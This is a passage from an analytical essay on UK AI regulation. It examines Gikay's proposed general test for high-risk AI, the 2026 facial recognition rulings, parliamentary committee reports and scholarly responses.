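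Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy and lost in April 2026. Local Government Lawyer, a legal news site, reports that the High Court found the policy compatible with the rights to privacy, expression and assembly, and rejected the claim that it gave officers too much discretion over when, where and against whom to use the cameras. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) explains that the question was whether the policy was clear and foreseeable enough, a narrow framing that left other important questions open. Bias is one of them, and the court remarked that the risk of racial discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted", as quoted in Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. *High Court challenge to Met Police's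 controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported on the day of the ruling that an appeal was planned.

Together, the two cases give Gikay some support. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. By 2026 the London force had a policy with enough limits to satisfy the High Court, and Parliament had not passed a facial recognition law in between.

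Meanwhile, the police have expanded their use of the technology. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) describes a six-month pilot in Croydon in which more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. The force plans to put similar cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of the year. Campaigners now cite a man whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. It is unclear whether the match came from a live camera or a later search, and therefore whether the case ends the record that Gikay described.

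The government has since decided that police policy is not enough. On 4 November 2026 the policing minister, Sarah Jones, promised that the law would set "parameters and principles" for live facial recognition, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. A law about one technology in one sector, after years of trials and a public consultation, is incremental regulation much as Gikay imagines it. In 2023 he proposed national rules on watchlists and limits on where and when police use the cameras, though he thought secondary legislation or local policies would be enough. The process has also been slow, as TechRadar dates the first trials to 2015, and police will have scanned faces for more than a decade before Parliament sets specific rules.

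### Parliament's verdict in 2026

Two parliamentary committees examined the UK's approach in 2026, and neither thought existing law and regulators were sufficient. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, called for a new AI bill and a single independent regulator. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) describes the current law as "fragmented and difficult to navigate". The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country had an approach that was fit for purpose, so the committee was not asking the UK to copy the EU.

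Despite its headline, the committee, like Gikay, wants lighter rules for low-risk systems, a statutory basis for oversight, and someone to watch for harms across sectors. But the regulator it proposes could punish companies, whereas Gikay's AI Authority would only supervise other regulators. The committee would also ban some uses outright and require approval before others begin. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for developers and a ban on software that infers people's emotions.

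The February hearing exposed a weakness in how the UK gathers evidence. A parliamentary committee had asked in 2023 for an analysis of the gaps in AI regulation. When Chi Onwurah asked whether anyone had completed it, Narayan said he had not seen "a single look that says, 'Where are the gaps on AI?'" He was fairly confident about gaps within his own department's field, but could not speak for regulators outside it. Incremental regulation depends on someone noticing the harm, and Gikay wanted to give the AI Authority that job.

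Narayan gave an example of the method working. Ministers found that the Online Safety Act did not cover chatbots that neither connected users with each other nor searched the web, and they asked Parliament for powers to close the gap. He thought specific harms were easier to regulate than AI in general, and saw no reason for the law to treat AI differently from older statistical methods.

This approach is weakest for general-purpose models. A company trains such a model before anyone knows whether a bank, a school or a hospital will use it, so at that stage it belongs to no sector. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that UK law applies mainly when someone puts a system to use, and that regulators cannot test a system before release or block it if they consider the risk unacceptable. It also found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to their customers. Gikay criticises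 the EU AI Act for neglecting how large suppliers use contracts to escape responsibility, but he does not explain how sector regulators would do better.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, focuses on the most capable of these models. The UK has no legislative framework for their safety. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests them before release, but it relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. In February Narayan had seen no need to change this, since the institute already had better access to unreleased models than any other body in the world. The MPs replied, in effect, that a company could withdraw that access at any time. They identified ten gaps, including the absence of any power to halt deployment, of compulsory incident reporting, and of stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

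AI releases that can't be undone are a problem for Lindblom's theory as well as for UK policy. Small steps are attractive because a regulator can correct mistakes. But once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy them, and no later rule will recall the copies. Waiting for evidence of harm is much more reasonable for a delivery robot, because its operator can take it off the street.

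The government has moved only part of the way. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary" and announced that AI would be a central focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The government's reply to the human rights committee was due on 14 November, and in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), campaigners complained about the delay. The government replied on 20 November, defending specialist regulators. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has put international agreement ahead of a domestic AI bill. A practical reason for that order is that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside UK jurisdiction. But an international agreement on powerful models would not oblige a UK regulator to apply the five principles to the banks, shops and employers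 in its sector.

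## Gikay's general test for high risk, and how scholars received the article

Gikay wants the UK to define high-risk AI by a general principle, under which any use of AI "likely to adversely affect public interest" would count as high-risk. The test would cover both AI built into products and AI supplied separately, so the UK would not need equivalents of the EU's two annexes. Regulators could still publish examples of high-risk uses, but other uses could also be high-risk.

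Gikay does not define "public interest" for the UK, but he seems to mean the interests that the EU AI Act protects, such as health, safety and fundamental rights.

### The model in data protection law

The design comes from Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that the UK kept in its own version after Brexit. Before an organisation uses personal data in a way "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms, it must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a study of the risks and the safeguards against them. To decide whether the risk is high, the organisation considers the nature, scope, context and purposes of the planned use.

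Article 35 gives three examples that always require an assessment:

- automated evaluation of people, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places

National data protection authorities can add their own lists of activities that do or do not need an assessment. A group of these authorities has also issued nine criteria to help organisations decide whether one is needed. Gikay wants the same structure for AI, where the statute sets out a principle and some examples, and regulators give more detailed guidance. Companies, individuals and campaign groups could all apply the test, and a court would make the final decision in a dispute.

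The GDPR comparison overlooks a difference in cost. A firm that is unsure whether Article 35 requires an assessment can do one anyway, but misjudging whether an AI system is high-risk could cost more if the label brings duties like the EU's, which Gikay estimates would cost €193,000 or more. He does not say what duties the label would bring in the UK, so the cost of a wrong guess there is unknown.

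The GDPR also gives the decision to the organisation that chooses how to use the data, because that organisation knows the context. Most of the EU's high-risk duties fall on the provider of an AI system, which may know much less about how each customer will use it.

### Three cases

In Brunel University London's press release, Gikay says that a delivery robot should count as low-risk in a warehouse but could be high-risk in a city. His test allows this because it is based on the robot's surroundings instead of its seats and wheels. The test could also account for safeguards such as a fail-safe or a limit on where the robot may go. But a heavy robot can also injure warehouse workers, so a regulator would still have to consider its weight and speed, and how well the owner keeps staff out of its path.

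The test does not settle who must classify the robot. A manufacturer may sell the same model to a warehouse and to a courier. It could build every robot to the high-risk standard, at the needless cost Gikay wants to avoid. Or it could sell a cheaper version only for warehouses and trust customers not to take it outside.

The word "likely" makes even the seemingly easy case of the street robot hard to classify. A slow robot is unlikely to hurt anyone on a single trip, but a fleet that makes a million trips a year will almost certainly knock someone over. It is unclear from the proposed wording whether to assess the risk per trip, per robot or across the fleet.

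Gikay's test also leaves out severity, mentioning only probability, whereas the EU AI Act's definition of risk includes both. Read literally, the test would cover a system that often causes minor annoyance and exclude one with a 1% chance of causing a disaster. He surely does not intend this, and a court might read severity into the test, but a statute should not depend on courts to do so.

Under Annex III, whether a bank's software for detecting money laundering is high-risk depends on whether the bank acts on behalf of the police. Under Gikay's test, it depends instead on the factual question of whether the software wrongly flags some groups more often than others. Gikay shows that it could, but he gives no error rates to show that this is likely.

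The examples would be more useful than the principle in deciding this case. If the UK copied the first example in Article 35, software that profiles customers and leads a bank to freeze their accounts would probably be high-risk, even without proof of bias. The test also has no rule for how to treat benefits. Catching money launderers serves the public interest, and a regulator would have to decide whether to weigh that against the harm to customers whom the software wrongly flags.

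### Legal uncertainty

Gikay admits that "adverse effect" could be subjective. The larger problem is that his wording sets no threshold for severity, so any adverse effect would count if it were likely enough. By contrast, the GDPR refers to "high risk", and the EU AI Act's rules on exemptions refer to "a significant risk of harm". Most AI that makes decisions about people leaves some of them worse off, so a strict regulator could classify nearly all of it as high-risk, and a lenient one hardly any.

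New uses of AI are especially hard to classify. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, separates risks, which have measurable probabilities, from uncertainties, which nobody can yet quantify. Many new uses begin as uncertainties. A general test can usefully cover uses that no legislator foresaw, but there is also the least evidence about whether harm from those uses is "likely".

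The appliedAI study could not classify 40% of the systems it examined. Al-Maamari (2025) concludes from the study, in *Between Innovation and Oversight*, that uncertainty may itself discourage investment.

Firms would also be the first to decide whether their own systems were high risk, which is what critics of the EU's Article 6(3) exemption feared. The EU at least makes providers register the systems they exempt. Gikay proposes no register, so a UK firm could decide that its system was not high risk and the regulator might never find out.

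Gikay replies that regulators can reduce the uncertainty by issuing guidance based on continuous monitoring of the market, and that some uncertainty is inevitable when technology is changing. The guidance is the most convincing part of his reply. Detailed guidance would resemble a list, but regulators could update it quickly, and the principle would still cover any dangerous use it omitted.

The monitoring depends on regulators having the staff and will to do it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces Article 35 in the UK, so its record is a fair guide. Unver and Odusola-Stevenson (2025), in *UK AI Governance at a Crossroads*, cite the Cambridge academic David Erdos's claim that the ICO received 28,582 complaints in 2024 but issued no GDPR fines or enforcement notices. The claim about fines is not quite right, since the ICO fined the Police Service of Northern Ireland £750,000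 that October. Even so, a firm that misclassified its own system would have had little reason to expect a penalty.

Courts can help only after someone sues, as in the South Wales Police case. A ruling under a context-based test may also be hard to apply elsewhere, since a judgment about one bank's software would not settle the law for another bank with different data and human checks.

### Would lighter rules help UK firms?

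Gikay expects critics to say that lighter rules would hurt UK firms because buyers worldwide want AI built to strict standards. He answers that firms selling only in the UK would avoid needless costs, while exporters would follow EU rules in any case and adjust to each market. He also doubts that the UK would gain much from leading on regulation. He writes that the EU will impose its rules on other countries "willy-nilly" and that the UK's real advantage is its potential to lead in innovation.

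The evidence for this is thin. Gikay relies on the two estimates from interested parties for costs. He cites Roberts and colleagues on the UK's potential, but they criticised the government's plan. He has no data on investment, start-ups or firms moving between the UK and the EU. He also doesn't say how many UK AI firms sell only in the UK, although those are the firms that would benefit.

The EU AI Act was not yet in force in June 2024, so nobody could have measured its effects. But the GDPR, from which Gikay took his test, was an obvious place to look for evidence. It had applied for six years, and economists had studied its effects on start-up investment and app development. Some of them found losses, which would have helped his case.

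Others argue that the UK approach could itself deter innovation. Wu and Liu (2023), in *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies*, write that entrepreneurs and investors need predictable, standardised rules to foresee regulatory risk, and that the UK's plan does not offer such rules. More generally, *Optimizing for happiness in EU technology policy* describes the belief that regulation stifles innovation as contested, and objects that the public bears most of the burden when governments act on it. A general test would make UK rules even less predictable, so it works against Gikay's own argument about innovation.

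Gikay's assumption that the EU has already set the world's rules is also open to dispute. Ebers argues that the AI Act will not produce a "Brussels effect", in which EU rules spread because global firms and other governments adopt them. If Ebers is right, the UK may have more to gain from writing good rules than Gikay thinks.

The UK's record on leadership is mixed. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) find that the UK lacks the EU's market power, the United States' influence over AI companies and China's economic weight. But they credit it with hosting the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, where the US and China signed a joint declaration, and with founding the world's first AI Safety Institute with £100 million of public money. The UK did both without a general AI law, which fits Gikay's view that it can be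 influential without one.

### Sanchez-Graells's case against the UK model

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, argued in The Conversation on 7 June 2023 that the UK should act more decisively if it hoped to lead on AI regulation. Gikay's piece appeared there the next day. Gikay's article cites Sanchez-Graells's piece but answers only the point about leadership.

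Sanchez-Graells (2023) had set out a fuller case that spring in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*, which describes the white paper as a plan to regulate AI "without doing anything much at all", since it created no new rules and no new regulator. The government had argued that a new AI regulator would cause confusion and conflict with existing ones. He found this argument odd, because the government's plan relied entirely on regulators working together.

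He also thought the five principles could weaken existing law. The white paper said AI systems "should" not undermine people's legal rights, although the law already forbids this. Even the statutory duty ministers were considering would only require regulators to take account of the principles. Sanchez-Graells wanted regulators to ensure that the organisations they supervise comply with all five. Gikay's position is fairly close, since he agrees that the principles need legal force.

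Gikay and Sanchez-Graells disagree most about public bodies. Gikay thinks fairness needs less new regulation there than in private companies, because public bodies already have an equality duty. Sanchez-Graells thinks the regulatory gaps are worst in the public sector, because much of it has no regulator or only one with a narrow mandate, and he wants a dedicated authority for AI there. The South Wales Police case supports Sanchez-Graells, since the force breached its equality duty.

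### Human rights impact assessments

The EU AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems to assess how those systems could affect fundamental rights. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or pricing life and health insurance. Gikay considers this too narrow because other private uses can also harm people's rights. He argues that a government could require such assessments under any regulatory approach, once it has decided what counts as high-risk.

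He is right, but this shows only that the UK could impose the duty, and he does not say who should have it. His test also requires someone to examine a system's effects on rights before knowing whether an assessment is compulsory, because harm to rights is what makes a system high-risk. The GDPR has the same problem, but its examples reduce it by making the answer obvious in common cases.

### How scholars received the article

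As of December 2026, searches for the title of Gikay's article on the web, arXiv and PubMed turn up no work that cites it. These searches can easily miss law journals and books, so scholars may have discussed it there. Several writers have addressed the same questions, and some of their conclusions are close to his.

Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, makes a similar diagnosis of the EU AI Act. He supports risk-based regulation but finds that the Act over-regulates some areas and under-regulates others, partly because it does not classify risk case by case. He also criticises it for relying too little on evidence and for not weighing risks against benefits. (CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported the research.)

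Gikay says the UK should avoid the EU's method, while Ebers thinks the EU can repair it. Ebers would use the Commission's guidelines and delegated acts, technical standards and codes of practice, and then revise the EU's laws for particular sectors. Events have not clearly favoured either view. The EU narrowed some of its over-broad rules in July 2026, but it did so by amending the Act, a more cumbersome step than those Ebers had in mind.

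Unver and Odusola-Stevenson do not cite Gikay, but their proposals for the UK are close to his coordinate sectoralism. They compared health care, education and legal services, and found binding rules specific to AI mainly in health care, where the medicines regulator checks AI that counts as a medical device. Schools and exam boards rely mostly on guidance, and lawyers on their general professional duties. In 2025 the High Court warned lawyers about case citations that AI had invented.

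They conclude that the UK should keep its sector regulators but give them minimum statutory duties and a lead authority. This authority could intervene when regulators fall short, whereas the one Gikay proposes could only make recommendations. They would also adopt some EU measures, such as incident reporting and basic obligations for high-risk systems.

Their findings support Gikay's demand for statutory duties, but the health care example complicates his argument. Health care is the strongest of the three sectors because the UK kept its medical device rules after Brexit, and those rules are the same kind of product safety law that he blames for the EU's closed lists.

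Al-Maamari, who compares the EU, the US, the UK and China, finds that the UK can respond quickly to new technology but may cover some sectors better than others. It can also confuse firms when several regulators have authority over one complex system. Gikay wants a central body to deal with both problems.

Ritchie and colleagues agree with Gikay on some uses of AI. For example, they would address algorithmic discrimination by updating existing equality law instead of writing separate rules for AI. They also favour principles over detailed rules, but they would have a new regulator apply those principles in overseeing the development of the most advanced models, a subject Gikay leaves out.

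Ritchie and colleagues also describe a case in which small changes to existing laws would work badly. An AI agent acting on its own may do something that would be a crime if a person did it, but UK law often bases responsibility on what someone knew or intended. Parliament could amend the Fraud Act, the Computer Misuse Act and dozens of other laws one at a time, but they would prefer one set of general principles on criminal liability for all of them.
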